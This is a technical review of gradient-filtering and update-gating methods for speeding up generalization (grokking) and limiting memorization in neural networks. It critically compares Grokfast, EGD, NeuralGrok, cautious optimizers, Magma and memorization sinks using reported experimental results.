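An experimenter can change the gradient before the optimizer uses it, without changing the optimizer. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Grokfast. They assume that the parts of the gradient that change quickly from step to step drive memorization, while the slowly changing parts drive generalization. If so, strengthening the slow parts should shorten the grokking delay.

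### How Grokfast works

At each step, Grokfast updates a running average $A_t$ of the gradients and adds a multiple of it to the current gradient $G_t$:

$$A_t = \beta A_{t-1} + (1-\beta)G_t, \qquad \hat G_t = G_t + \rho A_t$$

The optimizer then uses $\hat G_t$ in place of $G_t$. Typical values are 0.98 for the averaging factor β and 2 for the multiple ρ.

If a component of the gradient is constant, the average settles at the same value, so the filter multiplies the component by 1 + 2 = 3. If a component flips sign at every step, its average flips too, at a fraction $a$ of its size. The previous average then has the opposite sign to the current gradient, which gives

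$$a = -\beta a + (1-\beta), \qquad a = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta} = \frac{0.02}{1.98} \approx 0.01$$

The filter therefore multiplies this component by only 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.02. The table compares these gains with those of ordinary momentum, here Adam's running average with a factor of 0.9.

| Gradient component | Grokfast | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeats every 1,000 steps | 2.88 | 1.00 |
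| Repeats every 100 steps | 1.34 | 0.86 |
| Repeats every 10 steps | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| Flips sign every step | 1.02 | 0.05 |

Momentum also favours slow components, but it suppresses the fastest ones much more strongly than Grokfast does. It replaces the current gradient with an average, whereas Grokfast adds an average to the current gradient. Grokfast's average also reaches back about 50 steps instead of 10, so it separates a constant component from one that repeats every 100 steps, which momentum hardly does. Lee and colleagues ran Grokfast on top of Adam, which already uses momentum, so both effects were present.

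Adam divides out the overall size of the gradient, so the filter matters only if it changes the balance between the gradient's components. Suppose a weight's gradient has a small steady part and much larger noise that is independent from step to step. The filter triples the steady part but raises the gradient's typical size by only 6%, so Adam moves the weight nearly three times as fast in the steady direction. If the gradient is steady, Adam's steps stay almost the same.

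### Speedups and ablations

The main experiment trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97. An earlier version of the filter added five times the plain average of the last 100 gradients. The table shows when held-out accuracy reached 95%.

| Gradient passed to Adam | Weight decay | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | None | 39,890 |
| Gradient plus average | None | 2,940 |
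| Gradient plus average, from step 500 onward | None | 1,920 |
| Average alone, from step 500 onward | None | Never |
| Gradient plus average | 0.01 | 790 |
| Gradient plus running average (β = 0.98, ρ = 2) | 0.005 | 910 |

The plain average stores 100 past gradients and makes each step 2.4 times slower. The running average stores only one extra copy and hardly slows training, so it took less real time, 137 seconds compared with 292.

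The two-stage version, which starts filtering once the network has fitted the training data, was about a third faster than filtering from the start. This is a little awkward for the theory, because if the slow part of the gradient carried only the general solution, amplifying it from the beginning should not hurt.

Lee and colleagues report gains on other tasks too. A perceptron trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with enlarged starting weights, generalized after 2,001 steps instead of 44,022. A recurrent network's best held-out accuracy on film reviews rose from 84% to 90%, and a graph network's lowest held-out error on molecules fell by almost half.

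### How much of the speedup comes from weight decay?

The main result, a 50-fold speedup, compares a run that took 39,890 steps with neither the filter nor weight decay to one that took 790 steps with both. The filter alone gave a speedup of about 14-fold, and adding weight decay raised it to 50-fold. Lee and colleagues found that the same weight decay without the filter made training unstable, and they don't report a time for it.

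The confusion is worse in the experiment with handwritten digits. The filter used β = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, which strengthens a constant component of the gradient by 10% and a sign-flipping one by 1%. A change this small is unlikely to make a network generalize 22 times sooner. The filtered run also had a weight decay of 2.0. If the ordinary run used AdamW's default of 0.01, as the description of the setup suggests, the filtered run's decay was 200 times stronger.

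In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) tested the same weak filter with equal weight decay for all methods. They trained fully connected networks from ten random starts on each of five tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training (epochs) | Grokfast (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two signs among noise | 148 | 148 |
| Parity of three bits | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 of 10 runs) |
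| Digits, classification loss | 2,070 | 2,230 |
| Digits, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 of 10 runs) |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 |

None of the speedups was statistically significant, which makes weight decay the likely cause of the large gain on digits. However, the experiment was not a fair test of Grokfast at full strength, because Walker and colleagues chose the weak setting after trying four settings on a single random start.

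*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) used the stronger setting, β = 0.98 and ρ = 2. With a weight decay of 1.0, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 after a median of 16,150 epochs with Grokfast and 19,950 without it. Between runs with the same random start, the filter cut the time by a median of 23%. Holding the weight norm low had a much larger effect, making the same network grok a median of 8.6 times sooner than in ordinary training.

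The arithmetic of the filter predicts a small gain here. Howe trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no sampling noise for the filter to weaken relative to the steady part of the gradient. Grokfast may help more with small batches.

### Do slow components carry the general solution?

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) takes Grokfast's speedup as evidence that slowly varying gradient directions drive generalization. The speedup alone does not establish this, because the slow part of the gradient also pushes the network towards memorization. The training set is half of the multiplication table, about 4,700 pairs, so batches of 512 cover it in about nine steps. An average over 100 steps includes every pair about eleven times and therefore approximates the gradient on the whole training set. That gradient pushes the network towards storing the answers as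 well as computing them.

Training on the whole set at every step removes the fast gradient changes caused by random batches. If those changes caused the delay in generalization, networks trained this way should generalize quickly. Howe's ordinary runs used the whole set and still took almost 20,000 epochs to generalize.

The failure of the average alone is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network needs both slow and fast components. But an average of the last 100 gradients lags the current gradient by about 50 steps, which can make the weights overshoot. Since networks grok when trained on the whole set, this lag is a more likely cause of the failure than the missing fast components.

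Howe's main experiment shows that a persistent pull can also prevent generalization. An extra loss term pushed the network's internal features to be similar for all examples in the same group. When each group contained the pairs with the same sum, 22 of 30 networks generalized within 50,000 epochs. When the pairs were grouped by the difference a − b, which requires similar Fourier features, 14 of 15 did. With random groups, none of 20 did. The random groups stayed fixed throughout training, so their pull was presumably persistent too, but it was toward features that the network could produce only by memorizing.

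A filter that targets the right structure can work where one that targets slowly changing gradients fails. *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, an undated project page, tests a penalty on the parts of the embedding outside its five strongest frequencies. A one-layer transformer trained with this penalty grokked modular addition at epoch 1,416, but with Grokfast it did not grok. The penalty failed on multiplication because that task uses a different ordering of the numbers around the circle, while Grokfast led to grokking at epoch 41,688. Each result appears to come from a single run.

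Another, simpler explanation for Grokfast's gains is that amplifying the steady part of a noisy gradient resembles raising the learning rate. Singh and colleagues found that a higher learning rate makes transformers grok sooner at the same decay coefficient. Lee and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001 in the multiplication experiment. Running Adam without the filter at about three times that rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

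A more direct test would split the gradient into slow and fast parts during training and measure how much of each points towards the Fourier circuit. Slowness might be a useful proxy for something else, such as agreement between the gradients of different examples.

### Egalitarian gradient descent

Grokfast compares gradients over time. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, instead equalize the directions within a single gradient. Their method, EGD, replaces a layer's gradient matrix with

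$$\tilde G = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}G$$

Splitting the gradient into directions and strengths, $G = P\Sigma Q^\top$, shows what this does. Since $GG^\top = P\Sigma^2P^\top$,

$$\tilde G = P\Sigma^{-1}P^\top\, P\Sigma Q^\top = PQ^\top$$

The strengths cancel, leaving the orthogonalized matrix that Muon would approximate from the same gradient without momentum. EGD instead computes the directions explicitly.

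Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob motivate EGD with a linear classifier that has one strong and one weak input feature. If the weak feature has variance ε, gradient descent needs about 1/(ηε) steps to correct its weight, which is 1,000 steps for a learning rate η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Dividing the gradient by the features' variances reduces this to about 1/η, or 10 steps. However, EGD does not make this correction here. The gradient of a classifier with one output is a single row, so EGD only rescales it and leaves the imbalance between the features unchanged. The example therefore illustrates the idea but does not prove that EGD works.

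A two-layer perceptron trained on half of the addition table modulo 97 reached 95% held-out accuracy after 116 epochs with EGD, compared with 5,392 with plain SGD. The speedup in running time was smaller, with EGD taking 10.9 seconds and SGD 156.9. A variant that needs less computation per step, because it only rescales the gradient's columns to equal length, took 328 epochs and 10.3 seconds. As in the ablation of Muon, part of the gain may come from steps that remain large even when the training loss is small.

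### EGD against Grokfast

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob criticize Grokfast for storing past gradients, needing careful tuning and lacking a theoretical guarantee. The memory objection applies mainly to the version that stores 100 gradients. For the version that keeps a running average, Lee and colleagues measured an increase in memory use from 290 to only 294 megabytes. The tuning objection is stronger, because Grokfast's results vary so much with its settings. But a faster version of EGD also needs tuning, since it computes only the strongest directions and the experimenter must choose how many. On one parity task, 30 directions worked best and 40 failed.

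They also describe EGD as a simplified version of Grokfast because both strengthen weak components. But Grokfast strengthens slow components, and a weak component need not be slow. Suppose a gradient has a steady component of size 10 and another of size 0.1 that flips sign at every step, each in its own direction. Grokfast turns these into 30 and 0.102, increasing the ratio between them from 100 to about 294, while EGD removes the difference by making both equal to 1.

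Their direct comparisons used the digits task and modular multiplication with the settings from the Grokfast paper. For the transformer, they applied EGD to just one layer.

| Method | Digits, steps to 85% | Multiplication, steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW or Adam | 43,100 | 55,780 |
| Grokfast | 1,800 | 910 |
| EGD, all directions | 700 | 1,170 |
| EGD, strongest directions only | 500–600 | 980 |

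EGD did better on digits and slightly worse on multiplication, where the version with all directions was also very unstable. The last row is surprising because keeping only the strongest directions discards the weak ones that EGD was supposed to speed up. On digits, keeping four directions per layer worked better than the full method. In the perceptron on addition modulo 97, however, cutting the number to 64 doubled the time, to 237 epochs, so the weaker directions seemed to help there.

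To save time, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switch EGD off once validation accuracy passes a threshold. Training therefore depends on examples outside the training set, but only to decide when to switch EGD off.

### A filter learned from held-out examples

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) go further in *NeuralGrok*, which uses held-out examples to learn the filter itself. A small auxiliary network takes each entry of the gradient and gives it a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights $p$, and the filtered gradient is

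$$g' = c\,\frac{p \odot g}{\lVert p \odot g\rVert}$$

The constant $c$, usually 1, sets the length. The filter doesn't use information from earlier steps, so unlike Grokfast it cannot separate slow components from fast ones. It can only give some entries more weight than others according to their current values.

To train the filter, Zhou and colleagues set aside one fiftieth of the training data, or only about 94 pairs for arithmetic modulo 97. Every few steps, they make a trial update to a copy of the main network, measure the copy's loss on these examples, and adjust the filter to lower that loss. The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach 95% test accuracy with a weight decay of 0.001.

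| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast, last 100 gradients | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a × b mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | Failed | 8,853 | Failed | 1,896 |

NeuralGrok was fastest on every task but subtraction. It had no more labelled examples than the other methods, but it used some of them differently. The other methods train on the full set and improve only their fit to it. NeuralGrok's filter also gets feedback on 94 pairs that the network does not train on, which a lookup table of the training pairs would get wrong. Its speed therefore does not show that a rule based on training error alone could find the general solution as quickly. A closer comparison would let the other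 methods use those 94 pairs to choose their settings. The step counts also leave out the computation used for the trial updates.

Part of the gain may come from keeping the gradient's length constant. When Zhou and colleagues did this without a learned filter, training became more stable and the network learned the five-number task, which it had failed to learn with ordinary training. The learned filters also transferred poorly. A filter trained on another task did not remove the delay on subtraction, which suggests that no single pattern in the gradient's entries marks generalization on every task.

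With equal decay, Grokfast made little difference on addition and multiplication but helped on both tasks with subtraction. However, the table shows when accuracy first crossed the threshold, and accuracy later fluctuated widely under ordinary training and the running-average version.

### Fitting first and shrinking afterwards

If much of Grokfast's gain comes from weight decay, reducing the weights directly might work as well. An informal experiment from January 2026 trained a network to 99% accuracy on its training data and then added 0.01 times the squared weight norm to the loss. The network grokked modular arithmetic in roughly half as many steps as with Grokfast. After both methods were tuned, the penalty was still faster on addition and subtraction and tied on multiplication, while the network trained with Grokfast did not learn division within the 2,000-step limit. But accuracy with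 the penalty was unstable after grokking.

Both the speed and the instability make sense if the optimizer is Adam. Once the network has fitted the training data, most of the gradient comes from the penalty, and Adam follows it in steps about as large as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 can then reach zero in about 100 steps. AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.01 would need about 100,000 steps to shrink the same weight to a third of its size.

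Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) develop a similar two-stage method in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*. They first train without weight decay, then switch to SGD with decay λ and momentum

$$\mu = 1 - 2\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

At this momentum, the highest that avoids oscillation, each weight behaves like a damped spring returning to zero in directions that do not affect the training loss. With η = λ = 0.01, the momentum is 0.98, and the weights shrink in about 1/√(ηλ) = 100 steps instead of about 1/(ηλ) = 10,000. Most of that speedup comes from longer steps, since a momentum of 0.98 multiplies a steady gradient by 50. Plain gradient descent with a 50 times higher learning rate would take about 200 steps, if it remained stable.

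The method from Muscarnera and colleagues averaged 95% held-out accuracy on modular addition within a fixed training budget, compared with 70% for Adam and under 2% for AdamW, Muon and SGD. AdamW and Muon routinely solve this task elsewhere, so the budget or settings probably did not suit them. The comparison did not include Grokfast.

### A different solution or the same one sooner?

Lee and colleagues suggest that Grokfast leads to a different solution, because the weights ended up one-sixteenth as far from their starting values as in ordinary training. But they measured the ordinary network after 300,000 steps, and without weight decay its weights could keep growing long after it had learned the task. Much of the extra distance may therefore be a change in scale that doesn't affect the network's answers. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also found that EGD and SGD took the weights to different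 regions on modular arithmetic, but different weights can implement the same algorithm.

For plain gradient descent on the whole training set, the effect of Grokfast on the possible end points follows from its gain. Training with weight decay λ comes to rest where the loss gradient and the decay cancel, at $G + \lambda W = 0$. There the gradient is constant, so the filter triples it, and the condition becomes

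$$3G + \lambda W = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad G + \frac{\lambda}{3}W = 0$$

These are the resting points of ordinary training with a third of the weight decay. Without decay, the filter does not change the resting points, but it can still change which one the network reaches because it changes the path of training. This calculation does not apply to Adam.

Howe's measurements suggest that Grokfast mostly affects timing on modular addition. Across all 95 runs, including the five with Grokfast, structured features formed before any generalization and predicted it. This doesn't establish that networks trained with Grokfast used the same algorithm as the others. Showing that would require the kind of Fourier test that Sager and colleagues applied to other learning rules.

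Evidence suggests that EGD changes the learned function itself. EGD uses the same update as the spectral gradient descent that did poorly on unseen combinations in the routing task of Dragutinović and colleagues. Equalizing the directions can therefore speed up generalization on modular addition but prevent it on the routing task. Nobody appears to have run Grokfast on the routing task.

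## What happens when some updates are blocked?

Grokfast and EGD change the strength of different parts of the gradient but keep every part. Update gating blocks or shrinks some updates, which can be fixed in advance, chosen at random, or chosen by testing whether gradients from different examples agree. The usual argument for testing agreement is that learning a shared rule produces similar gradients across examples, because a change that improves the rule improves many answers at once. Memorizing an answer helps only one example, so the gradients for memorizing point in unrelated directions.

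Suppose three examples give a network with two weights the gradients (1, 10), (1, −9) and (1, 0). The gradients are identical for the first weight but all different for the second. Their average is (1, 1/3), so ordinary gradient descent changes both weights. The median, taken separately for each weight, is (1, 0), so an update that uses it changes only the first weight.

The median can also discard useful gradients. If only one example in ten depends on a weight, the other nine give that weight a gradient of zero, so the median is zero too. A strict agreement test therefore cannot distinguish a rare rule from a memorized answer.

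### Agreement between examples

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, built a theory of generalization on this argument. For $m$ examples with gradients $g_i$, they measure agreement by

$$m\alpha = m\,\frac{\left\lVert \frac1m\sum_i g_i\right\rVert^2}{\frac1m\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

This is roughly the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps at a given step. In the case above, it is 3 for the first weight alone and 0.006 for the second.

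ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, fitted both the photographs of ImageNet and pure noise images when trained on each set separately. In a sample of 50,000 images, training on one photograph improved the fit to about 20 images during most of the learning, while training on one noise image improved the fit to only one or two. The measure is crude, however. With AlexNet, an older network, it reached 40 images on noise. The gradients from different images hardly agreed in AlexNet's first layer but did agree in its later layers, and the average over the whole network hid this difference.

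Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether disagreement causes memorization by changing how the network combines gradients. They computed the gradients of three batches of 256 images and updated each weight with the median of the three instead of the average. They then replaced half of the training images with noise. The network reached 100% training accuracy with averaging but stayed just under 50% with the median, because it learned the photographs but not the noise. The generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy, was 77.13 points with averaging and 25.90 with the median.

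Nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from not fitting the noise. The figures imply a held-out accuracy of about 23% with averaging and at most about 24% with the median, so the network classified new images little better, if at all. On photographs alone, the gap fell only from 47.15 to 43.34 points.

Chatterjee and Zielinski also tested wrong labels on handwritten digits. For each weight, they clipped the largest and smallest of the 100 gradients in a batch. When they clipped eight at each end, the network largely failed to fit the wrong labels, but training sometimes became unstable, and accuracy fell after a certain point.

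Memorization is easier to block for noise images and wrong labels than for modular addition. A network can fit a noise image or a wrong label only by memorizing it, so blocking its gradient loses nothing. In modular addition, the gradient from an example such as 60 + 50 = 13 (mod 97) pushes the network towards both the lookup table and the general circuit, so blocking it would also remove the push towards the general circuit.

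### Comparing groups and batches

The AND-mask, which Giambattista Parascandolo and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares gradients from groups of examples collected under different conditions. It keeps the gradient for a weight only if its sign is the same in enough groups, and otherwise sets it to zero. If the three gradients in the opening example came from three groups and the mask required all three signs to match, the result would again be (1, 0).

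In *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024) apply one test to the whole gradient instead of a separate test to each weight. Their method, gradient agreement filtering, starts with the gradient of one random batch and adds the gradient of another only if the two point in similar enough directions. If no other batch passes, it skips the step. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, after mislabeling some of the pictures.

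| Share of wrong labels | Validation accuracy, averaging | Validation accuracy, filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 63% |
| 30% | 40% | 54% |
| 60% | 20% | 39% |
| 75% | 11% | 13% |

With wrong labels, the best threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This is about 100 times what chance would produce, since two random directions in the space of the network's 11 million weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0003. On pure noise, the similarity between batches stayed below 0.01 for almost all of training, even though the network memorized every label.

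The method also helped with realistic labelling mistakes. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which a human annotator had mislabelled 40.2% of the pictures, validation accuracy was 61.4% with filtering and 52.1% with averaging. Training accuracy was 59.6% with filtering and 100% with averaging, while 59.8% of the labels were correct. However, Chaubard and colleagues tuned the threshold for each experiment and compared their method with averaged runs that had already fitted the wrong labels. An averaged run stopped earlier might have done better. The gain also shrank with larger batches, because averaging many examples within a batch hides the differences between their gradients.

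### Gates that use momentum

Comparing the gradients of separate examples or batches takes extra memory or computation. Comparing the current gradient with the momentum takes less, because the optimizer already stores the momentum. Cautious optimizers, which Kaizhao Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, update a weight only if its current gradient has the same sign as its momentum. If the momentum is (1, 1/3) and the next gradient is (1, −9), the first weight changes and the second does not. Like Grokfast, this rule favours directions that persist over time, which may not be the directions the examples agree on.

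*MGUP* (Chang and Yuan, 2026) argues that an optimizer should shrink updates that disagree with the current gradient but never block them entirely. Its method multiplies each weight's momentum by its current gradient and ranks the weights by the result. By default, it doubles the step size for the top half and halves it for the rest.

They keep the small steps because full blocking can move a weight the wrong way. In their example, one data point has a gradient of $n$ and the other $n-1$ have gradients of −1, so the total is 1 and the weight should decrease. The momentum turns positive after the rare large gradient, then drifts back below zero. While the momentum is still positive, the cautious rule blocks the useful steps because the current gradient is −1. Once the momentum is negative, the signs agree, so the rule allows steps that increase the weight.

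The effect is easy to calculate for $n = 10$ if the examples come in a fixed order and the momentum keeps 90% of its value at each step. The table shows how far the weight moves in the right direction over one cycle, in units of the learning rate and without Adam's division. In the last column, the agreeing steps are doubled and the others are halved, as in a simple version of MGUP that uses only the signs.

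| Part of the cycle | Ordinary momentum | Full blocking | Doubling and halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gradient (1 step) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| Small gradients, momentum positive (4 steps) | 1.23 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Small gradients, momentum negative (5 steps) | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.83 |
| Total | 1.00 | −0.23 | 0.16 |

Full blocking discards most of the after-effect of the one unusual example, and the weight drifts away from the minimum. The median has the same weakness, since it discards evidence that only a few examples provide. Chang and Yuan prove that Adam with MGUP and without weight decay converges under standard assumptions, but their proof requires the smaller steps to be above zero.

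In practice, cautious optimizers rarely fail this badly. When Chang and Yuan trained a language model with 71 million weights, adding MGUP to AdamW made it reach a given loss 1.6 times as fast, and adding it to Muon made it about 1.2 times as fast. But they used one learning rate for all methods, and MGUP's default raises the average step by 25%, so part of the speedup may come from larger steps. When they tuned the learning rates to fine-tune a model on language-understanding tasks, the differences were small, with average scores of 85.15 for AdamW with MGUP, 84.74 for AdamW alone and 83.69 for cautious AdamW.

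### Blocking at random

Blocking updates can help even without a test of agreement. In *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026) divided a language model's weights into blocks. At every step, each block had a 50% chance of staying still. Otherwise its update was doubled, so the average update did not change. The optimizer kept updating momentum and its other running averages for every block.

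They explain the benefit through curvature. If Δ is the ordinary step for a block and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's curvatures within it, random blocking raises the expected loss after the step by about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

For a single weight with curvature 4 and a step of 0.1, the extra loss is 0.02. The extra loss is largest where the loss curves sharply, and Joo and colleagues interpret it as pushing training towards flatter regions. The formula alone does not show that this happens, because the optimizer does not compute its steps to reduce the extra loss.

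Their full method, Magma, adds a test of agreement. It multiplies each surviving step by a smoothed score based on the cosine similarity between the block's momentum and its current gradient:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\cos(\text{momentum},\,\text{gradient})/2}}$$

The score is 0.62 for identical directions, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0.38 for opposite ones. A block with a completely opposed gradient therefore still gets more than half the step of a block in full agreement. Because Magma drops the doubling, its average step is only 19–31% as long as the original optimizer's.

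Joo and colleagues tested Magma on Llama language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. They report perplexity, which measures the error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. At 1 billion weights, perplexity was 16.35 with Adam, 15.92 with cautious Adam, 14.52 with Muon and 13.19 with Magma on top of RMSProp.

At 130 million weights, random blocking alone gave about 85% of Magma's improvement over plain RMSProp. Perplexity was 22.64 with plain RMSProp, 21.81 with random blocking and 21.66 with Magma. A later version of the work, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in LLM Training*, reports that Magma improved 14 of 16 combinations of optimizer and model for standard language models. Joo and colleagues found no gain over AdamW with an image classifier.

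Lower loss does not show that a network has learned an algorithm, because a language model can also predict text better by storing more facts or common phrases. The experiments on MGUP and Magma did not include a task, such as modular arithmetic, that could distinguish learning an algorithm from memorizing.

### Freezing the weights from irrelevant inputs

Zhang and Liu tested blocking on tasks with known rules, using a fixed choice of weights instead of an agreement test. Their main task has 3,124 inputs, but only 80 matter, and these carry noisy readings of ten hidden signs, each +1 or −1. Another 320 inputs encode relations unrelated to the label, and the remaining 2,724 contain pure noise. For the hardest half of the examples, the label is the product of four of the signs. Without one particular sign of those four, the label can't be predicted better than chance, even from the other nine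 signs.

In one experiment, the first-layer weights from all 3,044 irrelevant inputs stayed frozen at their random starting values. The network still received these inputs but could not adapt its first layer to them. The table shows test accuracy on the hardest group.

| Treatment of the irrelevant inputs | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
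| Ordinary training, inputs set to zero in testing | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Weights frozen during training | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Inputs set to zero in training and testing | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
| Inputs set to zero in training only | 77.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |

Removing the irrelevant inputs after training did not help, so during training they had changed what the network learned from the relevant inputs, rather than only disturbing a network that already computed the right answer. Training a new output layer on the hidden features might still have recovered the answer, as it did in collapsed Muon networks, but Zhang and Liu did not try this.

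Noise is useful for memorizing because each example has a different noise pattern that identifies it. A linear classifier that sees only the 2,724 noise inputs and takes one gradient step on all 8,192 training examples, starting from zero weights, would classify about 72% of the training examples correctly and 50% of new ones. With more steps, it could fit more of the training labels without learning anything about the signs.

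Freezing only the weights from the noise inputs, or only those from the 320 unrelated inputs, left accuracy near 50%. The network may have been able to memorize using whichever set remained trainable, since even the smaller set has 81,920 weights, or ten per training example. Freezing both sets holds 779,264 of the network's 800,514 weights constant, so the benefit could come partly from having fewer trainable weights, regardless of which ones are frozen. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would test this.

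The improvement also doesn't prove that the networks learned to multiply four signs. A network must read one of the four, but because of how the hardest group is defined, it can guess the product of the other three correctly 75% of the time without reading one of them. That would be enough to reach the 68–71% seen with frozen weights. The group also contains only 192 combinations of the ten signs, with about 21 training examples for each, and the test examples were new noisy readings of these same combinations. A network could therefore memorize one answer per combination, using a much smaller lookup table than one that stores every training example. Testing on combinations absent from training could rule this out.

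Changing the optimizer did not have the same effect as freezing. Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimizer configurations with ordinary training, and all scored between 49.9% and 50.5% on the hardest group. Cautious AdamW, one of the 20, scored 50.1%, so its sign test evidently did not block the updates that mattered here.

In an earlier experiment with eight classes, freezing raised AdamW's overall accuracy from 44.7% to 95.1%, while SGD with momentum was already at 96.9% and gained little. The experiment used one random seed and a learning rate of 0.05 for every optimizer. That rate is very high for AdamW, so a lower one might have closed much of the gap without freezing.

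### Rare cases and shortcuts

Freezing can also remove differences between optimizers. In another of Zhang and Liu's tasks, freezing the weights from the noise inputs eliminated Muon's lead over SGD on the rarest type of example. Over three seeds, Muon's accuracy on that type ranged from 2 points below SGD's to half a point above it, so SGD did not clearly take the lead either.

Even Muon's original lead was only in accuracy. In a related set of ordinary runs, the average test loss was 48 with Muon, 0.63 with SGD and 1.64 with Adam. A network that always gave both answers a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The networks trained with Muon made fewer mistakes on the rare type, but they were extremely confident in some of their wrong answers.

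Misleading cues can be an obstacle too, not just irrelevant noise. In another task, the label was the majority vote of 17 hidden signs, while a stronger cue matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The Muon network relied on the cue most. Reversing the cue changed 74% of its answers, compared with 58% for Adam. When the cue contradicted the label, the Muon network was right only 25% of the time, compared with 36% for SGD and 38% for Adam. When Zhang and Liu removed the cue from training, all three networks reached about 80% accuracy overall, so each could learn the majority vote. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar reliance on an easy cue when they added label-revealing pixels to images of handwritten digits.

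Networks trained with Muon did not rely on shortcuts in every task, though. In the task with the rare type, reversing the misleading cue changed only 7% of their answers, slightly less than for SGD or Adam. That cue was weaker and matched the label in only about 65% of the training examples.

Removing distractions is sometimes not enough. Zhang and Liu tested a mixed task that combined the hierarchy of sign products with misleading cues, unrelated relations and noise. Even when they kept only the inputs carrying the relevant signs, accuracy on the hardest group was 52.4% with SGD, 51.1% with Adam and 50.7% with Muon.

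The mixed task had half as many hard examples, and its readings of the signs were noisier. Noise alone cannot explain the failure, because reading each of the four signs separately and multiplying them would still give the right label about 89% of the time in the hardest group, compared with 99% in the main task.

### Parity without distractions

The parity experiments, where the label is the product of $k$ hidden signs, contained no irrelevant inputs or misleading cues. The table adds the values of $k$ around the point where learning fails, along with the accuracy of an ideal classifier that knows how the data are generated. It also shows the average number of training examples per combination of signs, which is $8{,}192 / 2^k$.

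| Signs k | Examples per combination | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 32 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| 9 | 16 | 92.0% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 8 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 4 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 2 | 52.9% | 51.9% | 49.9% | 99.5% |
| 13 | 1 | 49.9% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 99.1% |

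All three optimizers exceeded 99.9% accuracy up to $k = 6$. Accuracy drops at larger $k$, as repeated combinations become scarce; at $k = 13$, there is on average only one example per combination. With 32 examples of each combination, a network can do well by learning a separate answer for each combination, because the test set contains new readings of the same combinations. High accuracy at small $k$ is therefore weak evidence that the network computes parity.

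At $k = 11$, all three optimizers reached between 78.6% and 79.6% training accuracy, but SGD did clearly better on new readings. This gap may depend on tuning. For every $k$ from 7 to 12, Muon did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so a lower rate might have helped it. SGD reached its best validation scores at $k = 11$ in the last 20 of 200 epochs, which suggests it had not finished learning.

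A more basic limit of the freezing experiments is that Zhang and Liu generated the data themselves, so they knew which inputs were irrelevant. With ordinary data, an experimenter would have to identify the harmful updates from the training run before knowing which solution the network will reach.

### Setting neurons aside for repeated text

For language models, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) uses an easier signal to obtain, which is whether a passage occurs more than once in the training text. Models often memorize repeated passages word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted material.

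In the first, strict version of blocking, repeated passages could change only one set of neurons, and all other text could change only the rest. This worsened the model's predictions on new text, because repeated passages also teach general features of language. Deleting the neurons for repeated passages after training made the predictions even worse, because the other neurons had trained with them active and had come to depend on their output.

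Memorization sinks avoid both problems. Most neurons are shared and learn from all text, while a smaller pool serves as sinks. Each passage has an identifying number that activates the same subset of sinks every time the passage appears. Because this subset changes from passage to passage, the shared neurons cannot come to depend on any particular sink. After training, the experimenter deletes the whole pool.

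The shared neurons can still memorize a passage, but the method relies on other text partly overwriting what they store before the passage appears again. The passage's sink neurons are active less often, so they keep more of what they store. When the passage next appears, the model already predicts it well with the sinks switched on, so the gradient is small and the shared neurons relearn less of the wording.

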